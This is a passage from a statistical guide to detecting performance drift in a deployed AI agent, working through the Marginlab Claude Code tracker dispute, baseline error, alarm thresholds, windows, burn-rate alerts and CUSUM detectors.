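For the example agent, the difference between a day's rate and the baseline has a standard error of 3.0 points if the baseline comes from a single day of 200 sessions. A two-week baseline of 2,800 sessions reduces this to 2.2 points, which is nearly as good as knowing the true rate. With the one-day baseline, the five-point rule has a false alarm chance of about 6%, compared with 1.6% if the true rate were known.

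That 6% is an average over all the baselines an operator might have measured, but each operator uses only one. If the agent scored 92% on the baseline day, the alarm sits at 87%, and 10% of normal days will set it off until someone measures the baseline again. If the agent scored 88%, the alarm sits at 83%, and the false alarm rate is only about 0.15%, but the rule misses more real drops. Both scores are within one standard error of the true rate, so neither would look unusual.

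Choosing the baseline period after looking at the scores makes it even harder to tell drift from noise. A period with unusually high scores was probably partly lucky, so later scores will tend to be lower even if the agent hasn't changed.

### The Marginlab alarm of January 2026

An alarm rule that left out the baseline's error led to a public dispute about a coding agent. Marginlab, an independent company, runs a daily test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It built the tracker after Anthropic reported earlier faults in its service. Each day the agent attempts 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software problems. In late January 2026 the tracker showed a statistically significant fall in the pass rate over the past month, from a baseline of 58% to 54% over 655 runs. The site frontpage reproduces the long argument that followed on Hacker News, a forum for programmers.

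Marginlab's method, as commenters quoted it, treats each task as a random pass-or-fail trial and computes 95% confidence intervals around the daily, weekly and monthly pass rates. It reports a significant difference on any of the three, which makes a false alarm more likely than with a single test. For 50 runs at a 58% pass rate, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 13.7 points, on each side. This is close to the 14-point band on the tracker's daily chart. One commenter cited a score of 50%, which is well inside the band. An unchanged agent would score that low or lower on about one day in six.

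The band narrows as the number of runs grows, which improves on a single fixed drop. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, an article about a later version of the tracker, lists bands of 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400.

For 655 runs at 58%, the standard error is 1.93 points if the baseline is exact, so the band is 3.8 points. A four-point fall barely exceeds that. Since both percentages are rounded, rounding alone could determine whether the fall counts as significant.

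A commenter called crazygringo objected that the tracker seemed to draw an interval around one pass rate and check whether the other fell outside it. Both rates are uncertain, so the interval should be around their difference. The quoted method doesn't include the number of runs behind the 58% baseline, but we can try several values.

| Runs behind the 58% baseline | Standard error of the difference | Four-point fall, in standard errors |
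|---|---|---|
| Exact baseline, no error | 1.9 points | 2.07 |
| 5,500 | 2.0 points | 1.96 |
| 1,500 | 2.3 points | 1.73 |
| 655 | 2.7 points | 1.47 |
| 350 | 3.3 points | 1.22 |
| 50 | 7.2 points | 0.55 |

The alarm remains statistically significant only if the baseline includes at least about 5,500 runs. Collecting that many at 50 runs a day would take 110 days, and Claude Opus 4.5 had been out for only about two months. Marginlab could have run a large batch for the baseline, but if each run is treated as a coin toss, as Marginlab does, the alarm is probably not significant.

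The coin-toss model may overestimate the noise, though. If the tracker uses the same 50 tasks every day, differences in difficulty cancel out and only run-to-run noise is left. Suppose that noise is half of the total variance, as Wang's curve predicts. The alarm would then remain valid with a baseline of only about 530 runs, or eleven days' worth. But busy servers or software changes could move a whole day's results together, adding noise that neither calculation includes. Comparing results task by task would resolve much of this uncertainty, which is not possible with the monthly averages alone.

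A commenter called eterm also questioned the chart's starting date, January 8, asking whether it was an unusually high point. Another replied that testing might simply have started then. That would be an innocent explanation, but it would also limit how many earlier runs the baseline could include.

**Could a known fault explain the fall?** A member of the Claude Code team wrote in the thread that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the product's harness (its scaffold) on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. Those three days cover at most 150 of the 655 runs. A four-point fall over 655 runs is 26 fewer passes than expected. To account for all 26, the fault would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by more than 17 points, to about 40%. That would have put most of the three daily scores outside the 14-point band.

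If the pass rate had instead been 50% on all three days, the loss would be 12 passes, which lowers the monthly rate by 1.8 points. The other 2.2 points would have to come from chance, and that is only a little more than one standard error even with an exact baseline. So the fault alone could not plausibly have caused the whole fall, but the fault and chance together could have. The evidence neither shows nor rules out a month-long decline in Claude Code.

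The tracker draws on the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. A SWE-bench co-author, posting as ofirpress, attributed much of the movement to the test's small size and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That is 1,500 to 3,000 daily runs instead of 50. By the coin-toss formula, this would shrink the daily band from about 14 points to between 1.8 and 2.5, but it would cost 30 to 60 times as much.

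The co-author added that overloaded servers at Anthropic could cause some of the variance. Another commenter answered that a tracker should measure this degradation, since users experience it too. Even a temporary slowdown is a real problem for users, but a test that runs once a day cannot show whether a drop is temporary or a lasting change in the agent.

### What fixed drops are good for

With enough data, statistical thresholds flag changes too small to matter, even though the Marginlab case makes them look like the obvious replacement for fixed thresholds.

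Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, using language models modified to run faster. Many of these models were quantized, meaning they store numbers with less precision. The Amazon researchers compared each modified model with its original on up to 25,282 benchmark questions. For the fixed rule, they used a threshold of two percentage points because an earlier paper had described differences up to that size as negligible.

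The fixed rule missed several statistically significant drops of 0.3 to 1.7 points. If nothing had really changed, the probability of seeing a drop of at least 1.7 points (the p-value) would have been far below one in a billion. The researchers conclude that a fixed accuracy threshold "cannot be robust across models and datasets".

They also reran one unmodified model, once with the same command and three times with different software or hardware settings that should make no difference. Its overall score moved by less than 0.15 points, but its score on one component of the benchmark rose by 0.53. A drop of that size would trigger a half-point threshold applied to each component, so such a threshold could flag a harmless change of hardware. The two-point threshold raised no false alarms in these four reruns.

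Whether missing those drops was an error depends on what the operator wanted to know. If a modification is supposed to leave the model's accuracy unchanged, a real 0.3-point drop means that something went wrong. If the operator wants to know whether the cheaper model is good enough, a 0.3-point drop may be acceptable, but a p-value can't determine that. Kübler and colleagues accept that a model with some accuracy loss can still be useful.

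A fixed drop at least makes the decision visible and easy to audit. For the example agent, a five-point drop means ten more failed sessions a day, and a manager can judge whether that is tolerable without understanding standard errors. The rule also works well with large samples. At 1,000 independent sessions, the five-point threshold almost never gives a false alarm and catches a seven-point drop 96% of the time.

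Fixed drops also depend less on getting the statistics right. In the earlier case of 20,000 sessions a day and an underlying rate that varies by about three points from day to day, an operator who treats the sessions as independent might set the alarm at three standard errors, or 0.6 points. It would then go off on about two normal days in five. An alarm set at a fixed five-point drop would go off on about one normal day in twenty, which is still too often but tolerable while the operator finds the error in the calculation.

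Changing the probe set can change what a fixed drop means. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions whose result is unlikely to change, since they cost money and provide little evidence of degradation. In one benchmark of 12,032 questions, 5,604 had the same result in all ten trial runs. Removing questions like these leaves the evidence for a drop about as strong but nearly doubles the size of the drop in points, so an operator who does this also has to reset the threshold.

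### Requiring a drop to be both clear and large

The obvious compromise is to require both. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing whether an agent has got worse after a change, reports a regression when two conditions hold:

$$p\text{-value} < \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{p}_{\text{baseline}} - \hat{p}_{\text{current}} \geq \delta.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm that the operator accepts per check, and $\delta$ is the smallest drop worth acting on. Hats mark measured rates. The first condition prevents alarms when the drop in a small sample could easily be noise, and the second prevents alarms on tiny drops in large samples.

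In practice the alarm goes off at whichever of the two drops is larger. Suppose the operator of the example agent chooses 1% for $\alpha$ and three points for $\delta$, and has a baseline from four weeks, or 5,600 sessions. Treating sessions as independent and using the normal approximation gives these thresholds:

| Sessions in the check | Drop needed for a 1% p-value | Drop that raises the alarm | True drop caught 80% of the time |
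|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 points | 9.9 points | 15 points |
| 200 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 7.3 points |
| 1,400 | 2.1 points | 3.0 points | 3.8 points |
| 20,000 | 1.1 points | 3.0 points | 3.4 points |

Noise determines the alarm threshold with a day of traffic, and the three-point minimum has no effect until there is enough traffic, such as a week's worth, for it to set the threshold instead. A larger standard error, measured from past daily scores, would raise the figures in the second column.

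A paired test gives a better p-value when the probe set repeats the same tasks. Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, which ignores every task with the same result both times. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that passed before and fail now, and $c$ the number that failed before and pass now. If the agent is unchanged, each of these $b+c$ tasks is equally likely to have flipped in either direction, so the p-value is the chance of getting at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin.

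Suppose 18 of 200 tasks flip, 13 for the worse and five for the better. The score drops by four points, with a p-value of 4.8%. If 40 tasks flip instead, 24 for the worse and 16 for the better, the drop is the same but the p-value is about 13%. A fixed-drop rule gives the same result in both cases, even though chance could much more easily produce the second.

The combined rule also misses a true drop of exactly $\delta$ about half the time, even with many sessions. The measured drop falls short of $\delta$ that often, and the second condition then blocks the alarm. Bhardwaj states a theorem that, with enough sessions, the rule catches a true drop of size $\delta$ with any chosen probability, such as 90%, but the proof covers only the p-value condition.

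The remedy is to choose a $\delta$ smaller than the drop the operator needs to catch. For a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% at an $\alpha$ of 5%, Bhardwaj's formula gives about 745 sessions on each side of the comparison, which is correct for the p-value condition alone. With $\delta$ set at three percentage points, about 900 sessions on each side would satisfy both conditions 90% of the time. The example agent would need four and a half days of traffic after the change to reach that number.

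The cost estimates in *AgentAssay* need a similar correction. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per test scenario, so testing 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run would cost $25,000 to $75,000. About 100 runs is enough if the 90% baseline is known exactly. If the baseline is estimated from the same number of runs as the new version, the paper's formula for comparing two versions gives about 214 runs for each, which would roughly double the cost of testing the new version alone.

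Bhardwaj's rule has a third outcome, "inconclusive", for checks that can support neither a pass nor a regression. In the paper's example, a related test checks whether an agent's true pass rate is at least 85%. An agent that scores 90% gets an inconclusive result after both 50 and 100 runs, because the 95% interval extends below 85%. It passes after 200 runs. An operator who sees no alarm on a day with 50 sessions has therefore learned little about whether the agent is fine.

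In the rule for regressions, however, "inconclusive" also covers a drop that is statistically clear but smaller than $\delta$. An agent with 20,000 sessions a day and a well-measured fall from 90% to 88% would get the same label as one with 30 sessions and no usable evidence. A dashboard should show these cases separately, because the first operator has a confirmed drop to look into next week, while the second needs more sessions.

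## How often should the score be checked, and over what window?

The error rates so far describe a single check, but an operator repeats the check every day. If a daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{30} \approx 0.79.$$

glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a software library, simulates this problem. An AI assistant makes things up in a constant 28% of its conversations, and the operator wants an alarm if the rate passes 30%. Each week the operator computes a fresh confidence interval from 100 judged conversations, 20 of which people also review. In 50 weeks without any change, the interval lay entirely above 30% four times. This was only one simulated run, but four needless investigations a year is a plausible result for a team that tests every week and never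 adjusts for it.

### Average run length

The **average run length** is the mean time until the first false alarm when nothing has changed. If each check independently has a chance $\alpha$ of a false alarm, the first one comes at check $k$ with probability $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{k-1}$, so the average run length is $1/\alpha$ checks. The expected number of false alarms in a month is $\alpha$ times the number of checks that month.

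| Rule | Average run length | False alarms in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% per check, daily | 20 days | 1.5 |
| Five-point drop (1.6%), daily | about 2 months | 0.5 |
| 1% per check, hourly | about 4 days | 7.2 |
| Five-point drop on each of 20 independent metrics, daily | 3.6 days | about 10 |

The five-point rule averages two months before its first false alarm, but it has a nearly 40% chance of giving one within 30 days and a 50% chance within about six weeks. SAS's *Constructing EWMA Charts*, a manual page from a statistics-software company, passes on the warning that a long average run length does not guarantee an acceptably low chance of an early false alarm.

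The same arithmetic gives the detection delay. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a text on statistical quality control, puts the average wait after a change at one divided by the chance that a single check catches it. The five-point rule has a 12% chance per day of catching a fall from 90% to 88%, so catching it takes about eight days on average. Catching a fall to 85% takes about two days.

Factories have traditionally set alarm limits three standard errors from the mean. If the data are normally distributed, a score falls that far below its mean by chance in 0.135% of checks, or about once in 740. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* calls the customary risk level "purely arbitrary" and leaves management to decide how many needless searches for a problem it will tolerate. It also warns that the 0.135% figure is wrong for skewed data. Failure counts are skewed because they can't go below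 zero but can rise far above the average. For the example agent, three standard errors means 33 or more failures in a day, which has an exact probability of 0.29%. With daily checks, false alarms come about every 11 months on average instead of every two years.

### Rechecking a growing sample

Some operators add each day's sessions to a running total and test the total again. Consecutive totals share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm rises with each test, though more slowly than it would with fresh samples. A two-sided test at the 5% level, repeated after each of a series of equal batches, has about a 19% chance of giving at least one false alarm within 10 tests and 37% within 100. With enough tests, a false alarm becomes certain. The 5% rate holds only when the operator fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. Always-valid monitors allow unlimited tests, but they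 take longer to detect a real change.

A cumulative average also responds more slowly to change the longer it runs. Suppose the example agent runs normally for 60 days and then its score falls to 85%. A week later, the overall average has dropped by only half a point, because it combines seven bad days with 60 normal ones. A monitor needs some way to discount old sessions, and a window is the simplest.

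Searching a past chart for its lowest point is another kind of repeated test. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, warns that a threshold suited to one date chosen in advance may no longer control false alarms when someone searches many dates for the largest change. In a typical month without drift, the example agent's worst day has 29 failures, a score of 85.5%. An investigator who finds that day on the chart after a user complaint therefore has little evidence of drift.

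### Many metrics

Every extra metric is another chance for a false alarm. If 20 independent metrics each have a 1.6% daily false-alarm rate, at least one will raise an alarm falsely on 28% of days. Splitting one score by customer, language or type of request has the same effect.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of metrics. If the chance of any false alarm is to stay at 1% per day, each of the 20 metrics is allowed 0.05%. For the example agent's pass rate, this moves the daily threshold from about 85% to 83%. Detecting a three-point drop with 80% power then takes about 1,800 sessions instead of 1,070, or nine days instead of a little over five.

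The correction works however the metrics are related, but Song points out that it is conservative because it ignores dependence. An agent's metrics often move together. For example, a session that ends in a human takeover has usually also failed its task. If all 20 metrics always moved together, the daily chance of a false alarm would be 1.6%, and the operator would be accepting slower detection for no benefit.

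Resampling can account for the dependence. The operator takes sessions from a normal period, shuffles them into a few thousand artificial days, and records the largest departure among the 20 metrics for each day. The threshold is the departure that only 1% of these days exceed. Shuffling whole sessions preserves the correlations between metrics measured on the same session. But if some whole days are better or worse than others, shuffling removes that variation and makes the threshold too low.

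An operator can save even more resources by setting alarms on only three or four metrics and checking the rest only during an investigation. A fault that shows up only in the other 16 or so will then go unnoticed for longer.

### How many sessions a window needs

The sample-size formula follows from two requirements on the threshold. Let $p_0$ be the normal pass rate, $p_1$ the degraded rate the operator wants to catch, and $\delta = p_0 - p_1$ the drop. A single session has a standard deviation of $s_0 = \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ at the normal rate and $s_1 = \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ at the degraded one, and dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the standard error for $n$ sessions. To keep the false alarm rate at $\alpha$, the threshold must lie $z_{1-\alpha}$ standard errors below $p_0$, where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. To catch the drop with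 power $1-\beta$, the threshold must also lie $z_{1-\beta}$ standard errors above $p_1$. With the smallest sufficient window, the two distances exactly fill the gap:

$$\delta = \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,s_0 + z_{1-\beta}\,s_1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,s_0 + z_{1-\beta}\,s_1}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the example of a production line that normally has 10% defective items, the same failure rate as the example agent. Detecting a rise to 20%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss, requires 102 items. Correcting for defects coming in whole numbers adds $1/\delta = 1/0.10 = 10$ items, for a total of 112.

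For the example agent, at a 1% false alarm rate and 80% power:

| Drop to detect | Sessions | Days at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 107 | 0.5 |
| 5 points | 400 | 2 |
| 3 points | 1,070 | 5.3 |
| 2 points | 2,360 | 12 |
| 1 point | 9,240 | 46 |

The whole-number correction would add 33 sessions to the three-point row and 100 to the last row. The formula relies on the normal approximation, which needs at least 50 sessions at a 10% failure rate and 500 at 1%, according to a criterion from NIST.

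Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many sessions. The same rule applies to repeated benchmark runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a one-point difference between two coding agents takes 36 full runs of each, four times as many as detecting a two-point difference. If the baseline contains no more sessions than the window, an operator needs roughly double the figures in the table.

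A 46-day window is too long for most purposes, so an operator with 200 sessions a day cannot realistically promise to catch one-point drops from live traffic. A probe set works better. With the 1.5-point standard error estimated earlier for 200 fixed tasks, and a baseline from many earlier runs, it takes about three runs (600 attempts) to detect a three-point drop and 23 runs to detect a one-point drop.

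The error rate in the formula is per window, so the time between false alarms depends on the window's length. With separate windows, a 1% rate gives one false alarm about every 535 days if each window holds 1,070 sessions, and one every 100 days if each window holds a single day. An easier way to set the rate is to divide the number of false alarms the team can accept in a year by the number of checks in that year.

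If sessions from the same user or company tend to fail together, the operator multiplies $n$ by the design effect. More traffic does not remove variation shared by a whole day. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) describes the same limit in chemical plants. If the example agent's underlying pass rate varies by three points from day to day, detecting a three-point drop takes about 15 days instead of five. It would still take ten with 20,000 sessions a day, so the operator of an agent like this has to count the window in days.

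### Separate, rolling and weighted windows

Once the operator has chosen a window length, they can lay out the windows in several ways. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts waiting for nine new measurements before plotting their average (separate windows) with moving a nine-measurement window forward each time a new one arrives (a rolling window).

Neighboring rolling windows share data. Two windows of $w$ days that start $j$ days apart have $w-j$ days in common, so if the days are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, their averages have covariance $(w-j)\sigma^2/w^2$. Each average has variance $\sigma^2/w$, which makes the correlation

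$$1 - \frac{j}{w}.$$

*The Moving Average Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) gives an example in which five-point windows three steps apart have a correlation of 0.40. Maghsoodloo warns that, because of this correlation, a run of points on one side of the line means less than it would on an ordinary chart. For a seven-day window updated daily, the correlation between consecutive values is 0.86. If the score is below its threshold on both Tuesday and Wednesday, the second reading adds little new information because the two windows share six of their seven days.

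Overlap also changes the false alarm rate. Based on simulated average run lengths in SAS's *The MACONTROL Procedure*, a five-day rolling average with a limit three standard errors below normal gives a false alarm about once in 1,050 days. Separate five-day windows with the same limit would give one about every 3,700 days, because the operator checks only a fifth as often. If each day's rolling average were independent of the others, false alarms would occur about once in 740 days. Daily updates therefore cause more false alarms than separate windows, but fewer than five times as many.

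An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) has no sharp edge. Each day the operator mixes the new score $X_i$ into the previous average:

$$E_i = rX_i + (1-r)E_{i-1}.$$

A score from $j$ days ago has weight $r(1-r)^j$, so old data fade out gradually. The standard error eventually settles at $\sqrt{r/(2-r)}$ times that of a single day's score. Setting $r = 2/(w+1)$ makes this factor $1/\sqrt{w}$, the same as for a rolling window of $w$ days. For example, $r = 0.25$ corresponds to a seven-day window.

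Suppose the example agent's average is 90%, each new score has a weight of 0.25, and the threshold is 88%. Four daily scores of 87%, 86%, 87% and 86% lower the average to 89.3%, 88.4%, 88.1% and 87.6%. The alarm goes off on the fourth day, although none of the four scores would have set off an alarm with a daily threshold of 85%.

To make the comparison fair, the table sets every rule to about the same false alarm rate, one in 250 to 260 days. The last two rows use SAS's run lengths, and the others follow from the normal distribution. SAS's EWMA figures are for charts that signal on rises as well as falls, so the table doubles their time between false alarms.

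| Rule | Threshold | Days to detect a 1.1-point fall | 2.1-point fall | 4.2-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each day on its own | 84.3% | 66 | 21 | 4.0 |
| Three days in a row | 87.9% | 43 | 13 | 4.2 |
| Separate five-day windows | 88.0% | 30 | 9.4 | 4.9 |
| Rolling five-day window | 87.6% | 27 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| EWMA, weight 0.25 | 88.0% | 23 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

Most of the reduction in detection time comes from averaging over several days. Sliding the window saves another day or two, and exponential weighting saves a little more. An operator who already has a five-day report and finds rolling windows hard to explain loses little by keeping the report.

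For the two smaller falls, the rule that requires three bad days in a row is slower than every kind of average in the table because it ignores how bad each day was. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running reliable online services, advises against such rules. In its example, the alarm goes off only after a service has failed continuously for a set time. Total outages of five minutes every ten minutes never trigger it because each recovery resets the clock.

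Averaging speeds up detection of small shifts, but heavy averaging can delay detection of large ones. Lucas and Saccucci computed average detection times for a rate of one false alarm in 500 checks. For a shift of one standard error, separate checks took 54.6 periods and an EWMA with a weight of 0.25 took 11. For a shift of three standard errors, separate checks took 2.2 periods, the same EWMA took 2.3, and an EWMA with heavier averaging (a weight of 0.05) took 3.5. The best weight was about 0.12 to 0.15 for the smaller shift and around 0.7 for the larger one. They suggest running separate checks and an EWMA together if a process could have small or large shifts.

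They also suggest giving the average a head start after a restart, because a first attempt at a repair often fails. The average begins halfway to the alarm limit instead of at its normal value. In their example of a process that was still faulty at the restart, the alarm went off at the third reading instead of the sixth. A head start would suit an agent that has just been restarted after a rollback.

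All of these run lengths assume that days are independent, so a problem at a service provider that lasts most of a week will cause more false alarms than the tables predict. Change-point detectors don't require a fixed window, but they still need a model of normal variation.

### Weekly cycles

Suppose the example agent passes 92% of sessions on weekdays and 85% at weekends, when customers bring different problems. Its weekly average is still 90%, but the five-point daily rule now goes off on about half of weekend days. A rolling five-day window has an expected score of 92% when it covers Monday to Friday and 89.2% when it includes a whole weekend. The score therefore rises and falls by nearly three points every week, even though the agent hasn't changed.

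A window of 7, 14 or 21 days always contains each weekday equally often, so differences between weekdays cancel out. For the three-point drop, it makes sense to round the 5.3 days in the sample-size table up to seven, which also raises the power from 80% to about 90%. Hourly windows have the same problem with time of day, which a 24-hour window solves.

Whole-week windows are slow to show a sudden failure on a Saturday. For faster checks, the operator can compare each day with earlier days of the same kind. Four past Saturdays give a baseline of 800 sessions, which raises the standard error of the comparison from 2.1 to about 2.4 points if the pass rate is near 90%. This increase is small, but four Saturdays are too few to estimate reliably how much Saturdays differ from one another.

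Song discusses a study that recorded which of 96 people were near each other on 232 days. A method located a change in finals week. To judge how surprising that change was, we need a model of day-to-day variation that includes any weekly pattern. We need the same kind of model to judge a dip in an agent's score in the last week of a quarter.

### Burn-rate alerts

Operators of large online services have long had to catch both sudden collapses and slow declines. Their best-known method for doing both comes from Google's chapter, and monitoring vendors have copied it. For example, Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* lists the same windows and multiples.

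A service level objective (SLO) is a target such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the share of requests that can fail without missing the target. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the allowed one. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. If every request fails, the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget runs out in about 43 minutes.

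To set an alarm, the operator decides what share of the budget may go before someone hears about it, and over what window. Thirty days have 720 hours, so

$$\text{burn rate} = \text{share of budget} \times \frac{720}{\text{window in hours}}.$$

Google recommends these starting values:

| Budget used | Long window | Burn rate | Error rate for a 99.9% target | Short window | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
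| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | 5 minutes | Page someone now |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | 30 minutes | Page someone now |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | 6 hours | Ticket for a working day |

The alarm sounds only while the averages over both the long and short windows are above the threshold. The short window, a twelfth as long as the other, makes the alarm stop soon after the problem ends. In Google's example, 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The one-hour average passes the threshold about five minutes in and stays above it for an hour after the errors end, but the alarm stops after only five minutes because the five-minute average has fallen below the threshold by then.

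Matching an alert's urgency to the speed of the decline also suits behavioral scores. A collapse needs a short window, a threshold far from normal and an immediate response, while a slow decline needs a long window, a threshold close to normal and a ticket. Google Cloud's *Alerting on budget burn rate* similarly describes a slow alert with a longer lookback to smooth out short-term variation.

Google's multiples are designed for a tiny error budget. The chapter notes that with a 90% target, the one-hour page can never go off, because 14.4 times the 10% budget is more than 100%. The six-hour page would go off only if at least 60% of sessions failed. The three-day ticket would go off about half the time for the example agent, because its normal failure rate uses up the whole budget. Lowering the target to 85% fixes the ticket but raises the six-hour page's threshold to a 90% failure rate.

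A burn-rate threshold is a fixed drop scaled to the window, so it also doesn't account for the extra noise when there are few requests. This is harmless for a service with thousands of requests a minute, but the example agent averages less than one session every five minutes. In Google's example of a service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target, a single failed request uses 13.9% of the month's error budget and pages an engineer.

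The operator can use the same two speeds for an agent and set the thresholds from the standard error. For the example agent, the operator could check the last 50 sessions every six hours and send a page if 14 or more failed, which is a score of 72% or lower. If sessions are independent, this rule gives a false alarm less than once in two years and catches a fall to 60% on 97% of checks. The operator could also open a ticket when the rolling seven-day score is 88% or lower. By SAS's figures, this rule gives a false alarm about every ten months and detects a three-point drop in five to six days. The false alarms from the two rules add up, so the operator needs a reason to add another window.

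The short confirming window works less well. It would help clear the alarm sooner after a repair, because if the agent drops to 80% for three days and someone repairs it, the seven-day score stays below 88% for another five days. But if the alarm also requires the latest day to score 88% or lower, a repaired agent still meets that condition on one day in five. An agent stuck at 87% scores above 88% on about three days in ten, which silences a correct alarm. Starting a new window at the repair avoids both problems, as long as the operator keeps the old data for the investigation.

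For services with little traffic, Google also recommends generating artificial requests, which for an agent means a probe set. It warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures among real users, so real and artificial requests belong in separate scores. It also suggests pooling small services that share a point of failure. For example, five agents that use the same model and payment system could share one score for detecting a bad model update. A complete failure of the smallest agent might barely move that score, so Google would keep a slower alarm on each agent.

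## How do change-point detectors work?

Under the five-point daily rule, neither a day with 29 failures nor a day with 12 raises an alarm, and the next day's check starts afresh. But when 20 failures are normal, a day with 29 is some evidence of drift, and several such days in a row are strong evidence. A change-point detector accumulates this evidence from day to day. The best known is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which needs to store only one number.

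### Shewhart charts and weighted averages

The oldest kind of control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s, uses only the current sample to decide whether to raise an alarm. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* describes an inspector who takes a sample of fixed size, raises an alarm if its average crosses a limit, and otherwise starts a new sample. The five-point daily rule is a Shewhart chart with samples of 200 sessions.

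*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) cites proofs that no other rule with the same false alarm rate is more likely than a Shewhart chart to catch a change in the first sample after it happens. This suits an agent whose performance collapses overnight. One sample usually isn't enough to reveal a small lasting drop, though, and the chart ignores earlier samples when it judges a new one. Quality engineers have tried adding alarm rules for runs of moderately bad points, but *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that such rules dramatically shorten the average run length, the average number of samples before an alarm.

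The exponentially weighted average keeps old scores but fixes their weights in advance. The operator would rather weight all scores since the drift began equally and ignore earlier ones, whether the agent drifted five days ago or this morning. CUSUM uses the data to determine how far back to look.

### CUSUM, one session at a time

E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954 for factory inspection. It starts by measuring how strongly each session supports one of two hypotheses. For the example agent, say these are a normal pass rate of 90% and a degraded rate of 87%. The measure is the log-likelihood ratio:

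$$z = \ln\frac{\text{probability of this result at the degraded rate}}{\text{probability of this result at the normal rate}}.$$

A failure has a probability of 13% at the degraded rate and 10% at the normal one, so it contributes $\ln(0.13/0.10) \approx 0.262$. A pass contributes $\ln(0.87/0.90) \approx -0.034$, so it takes nearly eight passes to cancel one failure. The logarithm lets the detector add the evidence from separate sessions, because the probabilities of independent events multiply.

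The detector keeps a running total $S$, which starts at zero and never goes below it:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t).$$

It raises an alarm when $S$ reaches a chosen height $h$. Eight sessions might go like this:

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| $z$ | −0.034 | 0.262 | −0.034 | −0.034 | 0.262 | −0.034 | 0.262 | −0.034 |
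| $S$ | 0 | 0.262 | 0.228 | 0.195 | 0.457 | 0.423 | 0.685 | 0.651 |

The first pass would have taken the total below zero, so it stays at zero. Without this reset, a long period of good behavior would delay detection of a later drop. A normal day of 200 sessions lowers the total by 0.86 on average, and a day at 87% raises it by 0.92. After 60 normal days, a total without the reset would be near −51. If the agent then fell to 87%, the total would take eight weeks to return to zero.

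Over several days, with an alarm height of 3.95, the same rule looks like this:

| Day | Failures out of 200 | Evidence from the day | $S$ at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 19 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 24 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Wednesday | 18 | −1.45 | 0 |
| Thursday | 27 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Friday | 25 | 0.63 | 1.84 |
| Saturday | 28 | 1.51 | 3.36 |
| Sunday | 26 | 0.92 | 4.28, alarm |

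No day reaches the 30 failures that would set off the five-point rule. The table applies the reset only at the end of each day, so a detector that updates after every session would show the same or higher totals.

The recursion has a second reading, which Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive. $S_t$ equals the largest total of evidence over all possible starting points for the drift:

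$$S_t = \max_{1 \le k \le t+1} \sum_{i=k}^{t} z_i,$$

where the empty sum at $k = t+1$ counts as zero. The detector therefore tests every possible start date at once, without storing any past sessions. *Change Detection Algorithms* describes the result as a sliding window of random size. The window begins just after $S$ was last at zero, which is also the best estimate of when the drift began. In the table that is Thursday, so an engineer would look first at what changed on Wednesday night.

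### How high to set the alarm

The height $h$ plays the part of the threshold. Let $\mu_0$ be the average of $z$ when the agent is normal and $\mu_1$ its average at the degraded rate. For the example agent they are

$$\mu_0 = 0.10(0.262) - 0.90(0.034) \approx -0.0043, \qquad \mu_1 = 0.13(0.262) - 0.87(0.034) \approx 0.0046.$$

So $S$ tends to fall before the change and rise after it. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses for its simplicity, takes this form for likelihood ratios:

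$$\text{average run length} \approx \frac{e^{H}-H-1}{|\mu_0|}, \qquad \text{average delay} \approx \frac{e^{-H}+H-1}{\mu_1}.$$

Both results are in sessions. $H$ is $h$ plus a small correction, about 0.1 here, because $S$ usually overshoots the alarm height.

The five-point daily rule gives a false alarm about every 61 days, or 12,200 sessions. Matching that rate requires an $H$ of about 4.05, so $h$ is about 3.95. The delay formula then gives a delay of 664 sessions, or 3.3 days, for a fall to 87%. The daily rule takes 4.4 days because each check has a 23% chance of catching the fall.

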